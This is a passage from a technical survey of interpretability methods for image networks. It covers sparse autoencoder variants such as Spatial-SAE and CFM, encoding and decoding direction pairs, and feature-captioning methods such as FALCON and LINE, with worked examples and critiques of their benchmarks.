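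ReLU autoencoders set negative values to zero after adding a learned constant, and JumpReLU autoencoders set values below a learned threshold to zero. TopK autoencoders keep the *k* largest values for each activation. BatchTopK autoencoders keep the largest values across a whole batch, so a complicated image region can use more directions than a plain one.

The autoencoder resembles the self-representation step of sparse subspace clustering, but it learns its building blocks instead of using other activations, and it treats each building block as a concept.

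### Why visual concepts break into pieces

When researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the patches of an image, the map of a concept often has holes. A direction for grass may be active in one patch of a lawn but not in the next, where a different direction is active instead. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to an implicit assumption in the objective that each patch's code is independent of the codes of neighbouring patches.

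The argument uses a standard result from statistics. If the reconstruction errors follow a normal distribution, minimising the objective is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior belief proportional to

exp(−λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|₁),

where *i* runs over the patches. The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor per patch, and such a product describes independent codes. A practical consequence is that shuffling the patches of an image, together with their codes, doesn't change the loss.

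Suppose two sets of coefficients reconstruct a row of four grass patches equally well. In the first, every patch has a coefficient of 1 for the same direction. In the second, the patches alternate between two directions, again with coefficients of 1. The penalty is 4λ in both cases, so the objective doesn't favor using the same direction for the whole row.

Mencattini and colleagues show that real activations depend on their neighbours. In DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. But this doesn't prove that the missing dependence causes the holes, because an autoencoder can learn sound directions from dependent data. The researchers also suggest another possible cause, which is that polysemantic directions may rebuild the activations better when the number of active directions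 is limited.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a smooth part *s*ᵢ and a local part *r*ᵢ. It adds this penalty to the reconstruction and sparsity terms:

(μ/2) [Σ *a*ᵢⱼ|*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ|² + κ Σ |*r*ᵢ|² − Σ *a*ᵢⱼ|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ|²].

The weights *a*ᵢⱼ link neighbouring patches. The first term penalises differences between their smooth codes, and the last rewards differences between their local codes, which are meant for edges and small objects. The middle term, with a suitable constant κ, keeps that reward from growing without limit. If the grass codes above are smooth codes and each link has a weight of 1, the first term is zero for the unbroken version and 3μ for the alternating version, where each of the three neighbouring pairs has a squared difference of 2.

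The encoder also changes. It estimates a patch's smooth code from only the neighbouring patches, then uses the local code to represent what the smooth code does not account for.

On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than an ordinary autoencoder in 96% of comparisons, averaged over the four versions. Mencattini and colleagues built these data from smooth and local parts, which suits their method, although they didn't follow its exact assumptions. Compared with an otherwise identical model in which μ was zero, the penalty improved the detection of active concepts by up to 6.9 percentage points, which is the most direct evidence that spatial dependence matters.

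One test used DINOv2's activations for photographs with labelled regions. It measured how well the best direction for each class marked that class's regions, relative to a classifier trained with the labels. With TopK, the score rose from 57.5 for the ordinary autoencoder to 65.4. A measure of how consistent the codes are within a region rose from 15.5 to 25.9, though some gain is almost guaranteed when training rewards smooth codes. Other interpretability scores also improved for all four versions. The comparison with ordinary autoencoders changes both the encoder and the penalty, so it can't separate their effects.

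The method reconstructs activations less accurately than an ordinary autoencoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.11 lower for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 lower for those that change quickly. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because most labelled concepts cover continuous regions. But human labels are also biased towards such regions, so a network that relies on fine, scattered detail could look more orderly than it is. HU-MCD's use of human-like segments raises a similar concern.

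Spatial-SAE represents each concept as a single direction, not as a group of directions or a multi-dimensional subspace. Its penalty links each direction's coefficients across patches. The smooth and local halves of the dictionary are two types of direction rather than two concepts. If a concept such as grass varies within a plane, a subspace could cover the variation, whereas Spatial-SAE would encourage neighbouring patches to use the same directions.

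### Separate directions for detecting and writing a concept

The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the network adds it to an activation. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call these the decoding and encoding directions. In the simplest case, an activation is

φ = α*e* + β*u*,

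where *e* is the encoding direction, α is the amount of the concept, and *u* is an unrelated direction called a distractor. A decoding direction *d* recovers α if *d* · *e* = 1 and *d* · *u* = 0.

Let *e* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). An activation with α = 2 and β = 5 is (5, 4). Its dot product with *e* is 5, which overstates the concept because the distractor also points partly along *e*. The decoding direction *d* = (1, −0.75) gives the correct value of 2. But *d* is the wrong direction for adding the concept, because adding it to the activation raises α by 1.56 and lowers β by 0.94. Adding *e* raises α by exactly 1 and leaves β unchanged.

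In methods with perpendicular concepts, the same direction can be used to detect a concept and to edit it. When concepts overlap, these two directions differ, so editing a network along the direction that detects one concept can also change others.

The method learns the detectors first in principle, though in practice it trains both directions together. Each detector is a linear classifier that decides whether a patch contains the concept. To find the matching encoding direction, the method takes the patches that the detector accepts and computes

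*e* = cov(φ, *d* · φ) / var(*d* · φ).

It leaves out the rejected patches because concepts can exclude each other. A patch labelled "car" is usually not a tree, so including the rejected patches as well would mix the tree direction, with a negative sign, into the estimate for cars.

The full objective is

minimise λ₁L_sparse + λ₂L_uncertain, subject to upper limits on five other losses.

L_sparse is low when each patch belongs to few concepts. The five limits require confident detectors, a wide margin between accepted and rejected patches, groups that are neither nearly empty nor too large, and decoding directions perpendicular to the other concepts' encoding directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues drop the last limit in one version of the method.

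The method uses the network's later layers through L_uncertain, which moves every patch's activation to a point where all the detectors are undecided and measures how evenly the network then spreads its probability over the classes. Training chooses directions that make this spread as even as possible. This assumes that a network without clear evidence for any concept favors no class, which is plausible, but a network could have a default class or rely on concepts missing from the set.

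In an artificial test with three concepts, the method recovered the encoding directions almost exactly. The typical error in the recovered amounts was 0.06, compared with 0.31 without the perpendicularity requirement. On a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, the researchers compared it with PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation, using 448 concepts for each method:

| | Patches covered | Average precision of the detectors for their assigned labels | Average influence on classes |
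|---|---|---|---|
| Direction pairs, with perpendicularity limit | 86% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 51% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| PCA | 75% | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Influence measures how consistently moving activations along a direction changes the class probabilities. The learned pairs were much easier to match to human labels, but they had less influence on average, although the method uses the network's predictions in training. Their average may be lower because narrow concepts affect only a few classes, while a PCA direction mixes many concepts and so affects many classes a little. An average over all classes would then favour PCA. The result still suggests that choosing directions for clear labels can reduce their influence.

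### A hierarchy of named directions

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a sparse autoencoder into an image model so that the model can use the autoencoder's concepts for classification, captioning and segmentation. It starts with CLIP's features for each image patch. These are noisy, so a small added layer averages the features of patches that another network, DINO, represents similarly. Unlike Spatial-SAE, which smooths the codes during training, CFM smooths the activations beforehand. Its concepts therefore describe the smoothed features and may not match what the original CLIP computes.

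The autoencoder has 8,192 directions, of which about 12 are active per patch. It is a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. Training asks several nested parts of the code to rebuild the same features *x*:

minimise Σᵢ |decode(*z*[1 : *l*ᵢ]) − *x*|².

The notation *z*[1 : *l*ᵢ] means the first *l*ᵢ coefficients, with the rest set to zero. If *l*₁ were 100, the first 100 directions would have to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own, so they would tend to represent broad concepts, while later directions add detail.

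CFM then looks for broader "parent" concepts. For each pair of concepts, it computes the share of one concept's total strength that falls in patches where the other is also active. If "sailboat" has strengths of 5, 3 and 2 in three patches and "ship" is active in the first two, the share is 8/10 = 0.8. If this exceeds a threshold, "ship" becomes a parent of "sailboat". A concept that is active almost everywhere could therefore become a parent of unrelated concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues had a language model judge the direction of the relationship in consistent and related pairs, and its judgments matched CFM's direction in about 80% of cases.

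CFM also uses the hierarchy to name concepts. It compares a concept's direction with CLIP's text vectors for a large vocabulary and picks the closest phrase. Because a later direction may encode only what distinguishes a sailboat from other ships, CFM first adds the parents' directions to the child's. This is the closest any of these sparse autoencoders comes to a grouped concept, but CFM still keeps the directions separate and doesn't treat the space they span as a unit.

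Replacing the features with concepts lowers accuracy only slightly. A linear classifier on CFM's concepts reached 78.9% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one on CLIP's ordinary features. CFM's average segmentation score was 41.3, compared with 41.4 for the smoothed features without the autoencoder. The concepts therefore retain most of the useful information, but 8,192 directions could do so even if many had unclear meanings. Wittenmayer and colleagues say the names still need improvement. They also found that larger dictionaries classified images better but scored lower on a measure of concept consistency.

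### Which methods researchers have compared

The main benchmarks in these papers leave out many comparisons between methods. Huang and Hahn provide the closest comparison between subspaces and sparse autoencoders, but they first grouped the autoencoder's directions into subspaces. Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA with random subspaces, an activation-only version of DRSA and two methods that use labelled concepts. They cite SSCCD but did not include it in their benchmark. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared direction pairs with PCA, matrix factorisation and single features. The Spatial-SAE results compare it with ordinary autoencoders, and the CFM results include two other methods that locate concepts in the image, SALF-CBM and PatchSAE.

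None of these benchmarks compares MCD with the newer methods on the same network and layer. The scores also measure different things, so comparing NDM's 0.71 with the direction pairs' 0.82 doesn't show which is better.

| Method | Unit found | Supervision | Orthogonality | Layer restrictions | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRSA | Subspace | Class scores, no concept labels | Strict | Needs an attribution method that reaches the layer | No gain from relevance in NFNet-F0 |
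| NDM | Subspace | None | Strict | None in principle; tests on language models | Too coarse for small properties |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Direction | None | Not required | None in principle | Fragmented image concepts |
| Spatial-SAE | Direction | Patch positions | Not required | Needs a grid of patches | Poorer reconstruction of fine detail |
| Direction pairs | Two directions per concept | Network's class predictions; labels only for naming | Only between one concept's decoding direction and the others' encoding directions, in one version | Needs class predictions from the later layers; tests on last convolutional layers | Less average influence than PCA |
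| CFM | Direction, with parents | Image–text training of CLIP | Not required | Needs patch features aligned with text | Imprecise names |

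## Captioning features with contrasting images

Most of these methods leave a person to work out what each cluster or direction represents. FALCON, the captioning method of Kalibhat and colleagues, automates this step. It describes each of a network's existing features with a short list of words, without learning new directions. To keep the list specific, it also captions images that resemble the feature's highly activating ones but barely activate it, and deletes any word that fits both sets.

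### From strong activations to words

FALCON needs a probe dataset and a large collection of captions. Kalibhat and colleagues used the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set as the probe dataset and took captions from LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned images from the web. FALCON captions a feature in six steps.

1. The network processes every probe image. FALCON scales the feature vectors to length 1 and selects the images on which the feature exceeds the threshold α.
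2. A heatmap method called GradCAM marks the part of each selected image that activates the feature, and FALCON crops the image to that part.
3. CLIP compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, and FALCON keeps the five with the highest cosine similarity.
4. FALCON extracts nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives from these captions. It drops words that contain digits or special characters, and general words such as "photo" and "background".
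5. It scores the remaining words and keeps those above a cut-off.
6. It captions the contrasting images and removes the words it finds there from the list.

GradCAM uses gradients to measure how strongly each channel of a convolutional layer influences a chosen output, then adds up the channels' grids, weighted by this influence. If the layer is the last convolutional one, each feature is the average of its own channel, so the heatmap is that channel's 7 by 7 grid. The crop is coarse, but it keeps much of the background out of the captions. It also lets the captions for different features describe different parts of one photograph. In a picture of a laptop, one feature's crop led to the word "screen" and another's to "keyboard".

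A captioning model such as BLIP-2 could write the captions instead. Kalibhat and colleagues prefer a fixed collection because users can shrink or extend it to suit the network without retraining anything, and because each caption has a similarity value that helps identify bad matches. But FALCON can only find what CLIP recognises and the captions mention. For a network trained on chest X-rays, the researchers suggest a medical version of CLIP and a vocabulary from radiology reports.

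### The Word Score

Each word takes on the similarity of the caption it comes from. If several of an image's five captions contain the word, FALCON uses the highest similarity, and if none does, the value is 0. The Word Score is the average over the *n* highly activating images:

Word Score(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ_q max_p C_q,p(*w*),

where C_q,p(*w*) is the similarity between image *q* and its caption *p* if the caption contains *w*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three images, and "striped" occurs in captions with similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 for the first two but in none for the third. Its score is (0.30 + 0.28 + 0)/3 = 0.193.

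The cut-off of 0.08 is quite low. At a typical similarity of 0.30, a word passes if it occurs for 0.08/0.30, or about 27%, of the images. With eleven images, the minimum FALCON requires, a word can therefore appear in a feature's description even if it occurs for only three of them.

The score is also a weak measure of how well the word itself fits. An image's five closest captions are likely to have similar values, so the score mostly reflects how many images have the word in their closest captions. Every word in a caption gets the whole caption's similarity. If the closest caption is "white dog on a Persian rug", then "Persian" gets the same value as "dog", even if the crop shows no rug. Averaging over many images removes most such accidents, but one feature that responds to pineapples still got the phrase "tenti pineapple". Synonyms also split the score. If half the images have captions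 with "car" and the other half have captions with "automobile", each word scores about 0.15.

### Finding the contrasting images

The shaggy dogs that activate feature 10 belong to a network trained without labels by a method called SimCLR. They are komondors, Hungarian sheepdogs whose white coats hang in cords. FALCON's first list for the feature was:

| Word | Score | Implied share of images |
|---|---|---|
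| white | 0.37 | 100% |
| dog | 0.30 | 81% |
| shaggy | 0.29 | 78% |
| coat | 0.26 | 70% |
| komondor | 0.20 | 54% |
| corded | 0.16 | 43% |

The last column gives the share of images for which each word would have occurred if every caption had a similarity of 0.37. The most general words have the highest scores. Ranking by Word Score alone would therefore make the feature look like a detector of white dogs, although many white dogs hardly activate it.

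FALCON finds such dogs by searching the probe dataset for images that meet two conditions:

*h*ᵢ < ε and *h*_rest · μ_rest ≥ β.

Here *h*ᵢ is the image's value on the target feature and ε is that feature's average over the dataset. The vector *h*_rest contains the image's other features, and μ_rest is the average of the same features over the highly activating images. Kalibhat and colleagues set β to 0.7. A contrasting image is below average on the target feature but similar to the highly activating images on the other features.

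Suppose a network has three features, for cords, white dogs and grass, and the cord feature is the target. Two highly activating images have the vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Removing the target feature leaves (0.8, 0) and (0.64, 0.48), which average to (0.72, 0.24). The dot product with this average is 0.72 for an image of a smooth-haired white dog, (0, 1, 0), which qualifies as a contrasting image, and 0.24 for an image of an empty lawn, (0, 0, 1), which doesn't.

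For feature 10, the contrasting images also produced the words "dog" and "white". FALCON removed both, which left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The contrasting images for another SimCLR feature showed vans that looked much like the vehicles in its highly activating images. The words left after deletion included "ambulance" and "side", which suggests that the feature responds to emergency vehicles seen from the side.

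### What the deletions can get wrong

The remaining words separate one set of images from another, but they aren't a full description. A komondor is a white dog, and without the breed's name, "shaggy", "coat" and "corded" could describe a winter jacket. Smooth-haired white dogs that don't activate the feature show that being a white dog isn't sufficient to activate it, but not whether it is necessary. Testing this would require photographs of corded things that aren't dogs, such as mops, and FALCON doesn't look for them.

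FALCON may delete some words by mistake, because it crops the highly activating images but captions the contrasting images whole. Suppose a feature responds to the red breast of a robin, and several contrasting images show brown birds in front of red barns. The captions mention the barns, so FALCON deletes "red", even though it was the right word. If the same cut-off of 0.08 applies to both sets, FALCON can delete a word that occurs for every highly activating image because it also occurs for about a quarter of the contrasting images.

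FALCON can also fail when a network represents a concept with several features. If ten features respond to komondors, an image can resemble the highly activating images on nine of them and still activate the last one only weakly. That image probably shows a komondor, so FALCON would delete the breed's name from the last feature's caption. This did not happen for feature 10, but superposition predicts that concepts often share features in this way.

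Sometimes there are no contrasting images, as with one of the feature pairs that Kalibhat and colleagues use as examples. The probe dataset may lack suitable photographs, or the highly activating images may be too varied. In the three-feature example, suppose the highly activating images were (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The average of their other features would be (0.4, 0.4), which has a length of 0.57. Since *h*_rest is never longer than 1, its dot product with this average can't reach 0.7, however large the dataset is. The condition can therefore fail for strongly polysemantic features, which are particularly at risk of being given a misleading word.

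### Subtracting instead of deleting

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, call the deletion of words brittle because a word can be partly relevant. They keep the contrasting images but apply the contrast to CLIP's image vectors before choosing any words. For each highly activating image, they find the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those with below-average activation. If *p* and *q* are the CLIP vectors of the two images, scaled to length 1, the method computes

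*v* = *p* − γ(*p* · *q*)*q*,

where γ is between 0 and 1. It adds up these vectors, giving more weight to images with stronger activations, and picks the label whose text vector matches the result best.

Suppose a feature responds to cartons, and its highly activating images often show cats sitting in them. In a simplified space with one axis for cartons and one for cats, let *p* = (0.6, 0.8) and let the contrasting image be a cat alone, *q* = (0, 1). Without subtraction, the best label is "cat". Subtraction gives *v* = (0.6, 0) with γ = 1 and *v* = (0.6, 0.4) with γ = 0.5, so the best label is "carton" in both cases. With γ = 0.5, *v* keeps part of the cat component, whereas FALCON would have to either keep the word "cat" or delete it.

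Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels by generating pictures from them and measuring how strongly each feature responded, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probe images. They did this for 200 features from each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. With a fixed list of possible labels, an earlier method without subtraction averaged 35.7% across the four models, and full subtraction averaged 40.9%. The new method also weights the images differently, but in a ResNet-50 the score rose steadily as γ increased from 0 to 1, so the contrast itself seems to help.

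The gain is moderate, and subtraction can make a label worse. For one feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar surroundings. Subtracting them removed much of the animal content, and the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

In photographs of skin lesions, the highly activating and contrasting images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction removed most of the useful information too. When the diagnostic classes were the only possible labels, the average correlation between label and activation was 0.12 with full subtraction and 0.18 with the earlier method. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that a small or specialised dataset may not contain good contrasting images.

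### How many features qualify

The claim that individual features explain less than 20% of the space depends on the threshold α that Kalibhat and colleagues chose and on their requirement that more than ten images exceed it. They set α for each network at the average of all its scaled activations plus 16 standard deviations. The table gives the results for seven ResNet-50s, six of them trained without labels.

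| Training | α | Features that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.27 | 0.68% |
| SwAV | 0.31 | 6.00% |
| SimSiam | 0.32 | 8.00% |
| DINO | 0.14 | 16.66% |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 17.70% |
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 21.92% |
| BYOL | 0.24 | 25.63% |

The seven percentages vary widely, and two are above 20%. Each network has 2,048 features, so 25.63% is 525 features and 0.68% is 14. On these figures alone, the network trained with labels would be by far the hardest to explain. But Kalibhat and colleagues also captioned randomly chosen features from several layers of a ResNet-50 trained with labels, and report that the words suited the images. The captions for early layers named colours and geometric patterns, and those for later layers were more detailed.

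The threshold is hard to exceed because the feature vectors have length 1. To exceed 0.34, a feature must account for more than 0.34², or about 11.6%, of the vector's squared length, so at most eight features can exceed the threshold on any one image. If all 2,048 features contributed equally, each would account for about 0.05%. A network that spreads information over many moderately active features will have few that qualify, even if each has a clear meaning. The DINO network's lower threshold requires a share of only about 2%, so the rule isn't equally strict for every network.

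Whether a feature meets the ten-image requirement depends partly on the size of the probe dataset. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 per class, and a feature that responds perfectly to something shown in only ten of them doesn't qualify. The training set is about 26 times as large. A feature of the same network with one strong activation in the validation set might have around 26 in the training set, and would qualify there.

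The share of qualifying features therefore measures how often a single feature dominates a vector, not how many features people could understand, since even the polysemantic feature for mushrooms and water towers qualifies.

In an independent test, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (*CoSy*, 2024) ran FALCON with its original filters on a ResNet18. These filters also require an average CLIP similarity above 0.8 among a feature's images. Only 7 of 128 features passed in the second block of layers, 5 of 256 in the third and 15 of 512 in the fourth, or about 3% overall.

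Kopf and colleagues then turned the filters off to caption randomly chosen features, and tested the descriptions with generated pictures. The features responded to these pictures about as strongly as to unrelated photographs, so the descriptions were no better than random guesses. The test is partly unfair, since FALCON's inventors never claimed that it could explain such features. But FALCON's descriptions of the few features that passed the filters still scored lower than those of two other methods.

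### Groups of features

Kalibhat and colleagues try to explain more of the space by considering several features together. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. For each probe image, list every feature that exceeds α.
2. Put images with the same list together. The list is the feature group.
3. Discard groups with ten or fewer images.
4. Compute the average CLIP similarity among the images of each remaining group, and keep the group if it exceeds a threshold γ (unrelated to the γ used for subtraction).

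Suppose two images exceed α on features 763 and 1927, one on 763 and 1007, and one on 763 alone. These images form three groups, and an image that exceeds α on 763, 1927 and 10 would form a fourth. The procedure makes one pass through the images and considers only the feature combinations that occur in them, although Bouanani and colleagues describe it as a combinatorial search. Most groups contain one or two features, and the largest contain nine.

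FALCON captions a group much as it captions a single feature. Contrasting images must have low activations for every feature in the group, and the crop is the area where all the features' heatmaps overlap. That area can be empty because the algorithm uses activations averaged over the whole image. For example, the laptop photograph strongly activates both the screen feature and the keyboard feature, but in different places.

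In the main example, feature 763 of the DINO network selects morels when paired with feature 1927 and coral reefs when paired with feature 1007. The words for these pairs include "false morel" and "anemone". For each pair, FALCON finds a description that would not fit either feature's images as a whole.

Kalibhat and colleagues found between 182 and 293 interpretable groups in five ResNet-50s trained without labels, and 91 in the one trained with labels. They conclude that groups can explain a much larger part of the space than single features can, but this doesn't follow if α stays the same. If feature 763 belongs to a group with more than ten images, it exceeds α on more than ten images, so it had already qualified as a single feature. Groups can therefore help explain polysemantic features that had already qualified, but they can't bring in new ones.

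Adding such features requires a lower α, which the researchers say is acceptable for groups. They may have used a lower α for the network trained with labels, since otherwise its 91 groups would have to come from only 14 features. If so, some of the apparent improvement comes from changing the threshold.

### Groups are not subspaces

These groups differ from the subspaces that clustering finds, although the title of their paper uses the word "subspaces". A feature group is a set of existing coordinates that are all high on the same images, whereas a linear subspace contains every weighted sum of its directions. With a threshold of α = 0.14, an image with activations of 0.15 on both features belongs to the group. An image with activations of 0.30 and 0.05 does not, even though its projection onto the plane of the two features is longer.

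An image can also belong to the group when other features account for most of its vector's squared length. Two activations of 0.15 contribute only 4.5%, and membership does not depend on the other 2,046 features. Sparse subspace clustering instead groups vectors by whether they can be rebuilt from one another.

The algorithm can also miss a concept that clustering might find, because FALCON's groups can reveal only concepts that stand out on a few features. If the network represents a concept as a direction with a value of 0.1 on each of 100 features, the direction has length 1, but no feature reaches α, so no group appears.

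There is also no evidence that the network treats a group as a unit. In the last layer, a class's score contains one term for feature 763 and another for feature 1927, but no term for both being high at once.

### CLIP as both selector and captioner

The algorithm keeps a group only if its images are close together in CLIP's space, and FALCON then uses CLIP to caption them. Images that are close together in this space tend to have the same captions nearby, so their captions are likely to share words, which then get high Word Scores. If the images had identical CLIP vectors, they would all have the same five captions, and every word would get about the highest score possible. The surviving groups' high scores are therefore partly a result of selecting them with CLIP.

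The filter appears to be strict. Kopf and colleagues give its original threshold as 0.8, but in their tests, photographs and generated close-ups of the same ImageNet class had an average similarity of only 0.72 with the same version of CLIP. If a group's images share something that CLIP hardly represents, such as a fine texture or a type of image noise, the algorithm will probably discard the group. The group is then missing from the results because of a limitation of CLIP, but a reader could mistake its absence for a property of the network.

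Kalibhat and colleagues mention that other similarity measures could replace CLIP in the filter, including LPIPS, which compares images using the activations of another vision network. Replacing CLIP would remove the most direct circularity. It would also be fairer to apply the same filter to groups and single features, because the figure of less than 20% for single features comes from the activation threshold alone, whereas the groups counted as interpretable have also passed the similarity test.

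### Captions for misclassified photographs

The captions can help explain a network's mistakes. Kalibhat and colleagues take a linear classifier trained on the features, multiply each feature's activation by its weight for the predicted class, and look up the words for the features with the largest products. In one photograph, a classifier trained on SimCLR's features mistook a goose for a wing, and the words suggested that it had relied on the goose's resemblance to an aircraft in the sky. In another, it missed a mostly hidden green mamba, and the words were about trees and branches.

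The products are real parts of the class score, as in MCD, but the words come from other photographs and describe what usually activates a feature. A polysemantic feature may have responded to something else in the goose picture. The researchers did not edit the photographs to check whether removing the supposed cause would correct the prediction.

### Transferring captions from SimCLR to MoCo

Captioning every new network from scratch takes work, so Kalibhat and colleagues also tried to reuse the words. They ran the same images through a network with captions (trained with SimCLR) and one without (trained with MoCo, another method that needs no labels). They then looked for a matrix Z that predicts the first network's features from the second's:

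minimise ‖ZᵀH_MoCo − H_SimCLR‖²,

where each column of an H matrix is one image's feature vector. To transfer the words for a SimCLR feature, they find the MoCo features with the largest weights in its prediction. A weight counts as large if it exceeds the average by more than four standard deviations.

The researchers show seven examples. They transfer the words for car wheels to MoCo features 418 and 511, and the words for stair railings to feature 24. They report that the transferred words very closely match the images that most strongly activate the MoCo features. But this evidence is mainly visual and comes from a few features. They don't report a prediction error for new images or compare the results with randomly matched features.

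Their own examples give reason for caution. MoCo feature 139 receives the words for both komondors and pineapples. It might respond to both, perhaps because both have a rough, repetitive texture, or one of the matches could be wrong. Either way, "shaggy, coat, komondor, corded" would be an incomplete or false description of the feature.

A large weight also doesn't reliably show that a feature matters. A weight of 5 on a feature with a typical activation of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the prediction, while a weight of 1 on a feature with an activation of 0.1 adds twice as much. When two MoCo features nearly always rise and fall together, the weight can also be divided between them in many ways without changing the prediction much.

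Kalibhat and colleagues observe that Z becomes quite sparse when they keep only the large weights, and they take this as a sign that some directions in one network correspond to a small set of features in the other. But keeping only the values above a cutoff of four standard deviations would leave very few in any bell-shaped distribution. The highest feature number in their examples is 511, which suggests 512 features per network and 262,144 weights. If these weights were normally distributed, only about eight would remain.

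The FALCON paper also concludes that vision networks learn mostly similar concepts however they are trained. Its word lists for the ResNet-50s give less support to this. SimCLR's groups produced 676 different words and MoCo's produced 559. The lists shared 268 words, which is 48% of MoCo's and 40% of SimCLR's. The most frequent words overall were general ones such as "white", "head" and "face". Word overlap is an imperfect measure of shared concepts, because the lists could use different words for the same concept or the same general word for different concepts. A more direct test would be to run FALCON separately on the MoCo network and check how often its words for a feature agree with the transferred ones.

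## Captioning methods that test their own descriptions

FALCON builds its descriptions from photographs in the probe dataset and never tests them on new pictures. A description can fit a feature's highly activating images and still be wrong. Suppose a feature responds to school buses, and its top images all show one on a road. "Vehicle" is too broad, because lorries don't activate the feature. "School bus on a road" is too narrow, because school buses parked off the road activate it too. "Road" is wrong because roads appear in the pictures but have no effect on the feature. All three fit the top images, so only new pictures of lorries, parked buses and empty roads would reveal the errors.

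### How earlier methods choose their words

Network Dissection (2017) relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe how it works. The method enlarges a feature's activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the activation is in the feature's top 0.5%. For each concept it then computes the intersection over union,

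IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both),

and picks the concept with the highest value. If 100 pixels are marked, 300 are labelled "water" and 80 are both, the IoU is 80/320 = 0.25. The threshold penalises broad concepts. A concept that covers 5% of all pixels can't have an IoU above 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies inside it.

MILAN (2022) trains a small captioning network on annotations written by people and uses it to describe the images that most activate a feature. CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs no annotations. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each probe image, then picks the word whose scores best match the feature's activations across those images. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) uses one model to caption crops of the top images and a language model to condense the captions into candidate labels. An image generator then makes pictures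 of each candidate, and the method chooses a label based on how the feature responds to them.

The table's last column comes from *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025). They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how likely each ImageNet validation image was to show the described concept. They then correlated these estimates with the activations of features in a ResNet-50's last block.

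| Method | Is the test independent of the proposer? | What happens if the right concept is missing? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | No, the same labelled images select and score the concept | It returns the best-overlapping label | 0.124 |
| MILAN | It has no separate test | The captioner falls back on what its training annotations covered | 0.092 |
| CLIP-Dissect | No, CLIP's ratings are the basis for both | It returns the closest word in the list | 0.190 |
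| Describe-and-Dissect | Largely, because the network's response to new pictures decides | The test can only choose among the wrong candidates | 0.153 |

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection did poorly because Broden lacks the animal species that features in the late layers of ImageNet models often detect. Three of them helped develop Describe-and-Dissect, and two of those three also created CLIP-Dissect.

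### LINE: proposing and scoring in a loop

Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates once, whereas *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses its test results to propose better ones. It needs a feature's activations but not the network's weights or gradients. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes the concepts, and SDXL generates images of them.

1. The network processes 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The five class names with the highest average activation and five random ones form the initial scoreboard. LINE rescores all ten with generated pictures.
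2. The language model receives the scoreboard and a list of its own earlier proposals, which it must not repeat. It suggests one new concept of one to three words.
3. SDXL draws five pictures of the concept, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. The network processes the pictures, and the concept's score is the feature's average activation, (*a*₁ + … + *a*₅)/5.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model receives the three best concepts and proposes a more general one, which LINE scores in the same way. The method returns the concept with the highest score on the board.

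The search stops after ten rounds whether or not it has converged. When Zaigrajew and colleagues allowed 20 rounds, the results improved quickly for about the first five rounds, then steadily until the fifteenth.

For one feature of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, the initial scoreboard included "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model's second proposal, "flat surface", scored 0.11. Its third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46 and remained the best. In three of the ten rounds, the model proposed names that were already on the initial scoreboard, because the list of forbidden words covers only its own proposals. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

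The high score for "pool table" suggests the feature may have a second meaning. LINE didn't explore it, and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow only the highest-scoring path. Scoring by average activation also favours narrow descriptions. If a feature's activation is 2 for most dogs and 3 for komondors, "komondor" scores higher than "dog" even though the feature responds to all dogs.

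### How much the loop adds

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on 100 features from each of six networks. They used Kopf and colleagues' CoSy benchmark, which measures how often a generated picture of the label activates the feature more strongly than a random photograph does. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also computed correlations with SigLIP, which require no generated pictures. INVERT matches features to class labels.

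| Method | CoSy score | SigLIP correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with another generator, FLUX | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| Best concept on the initial scoreboard | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

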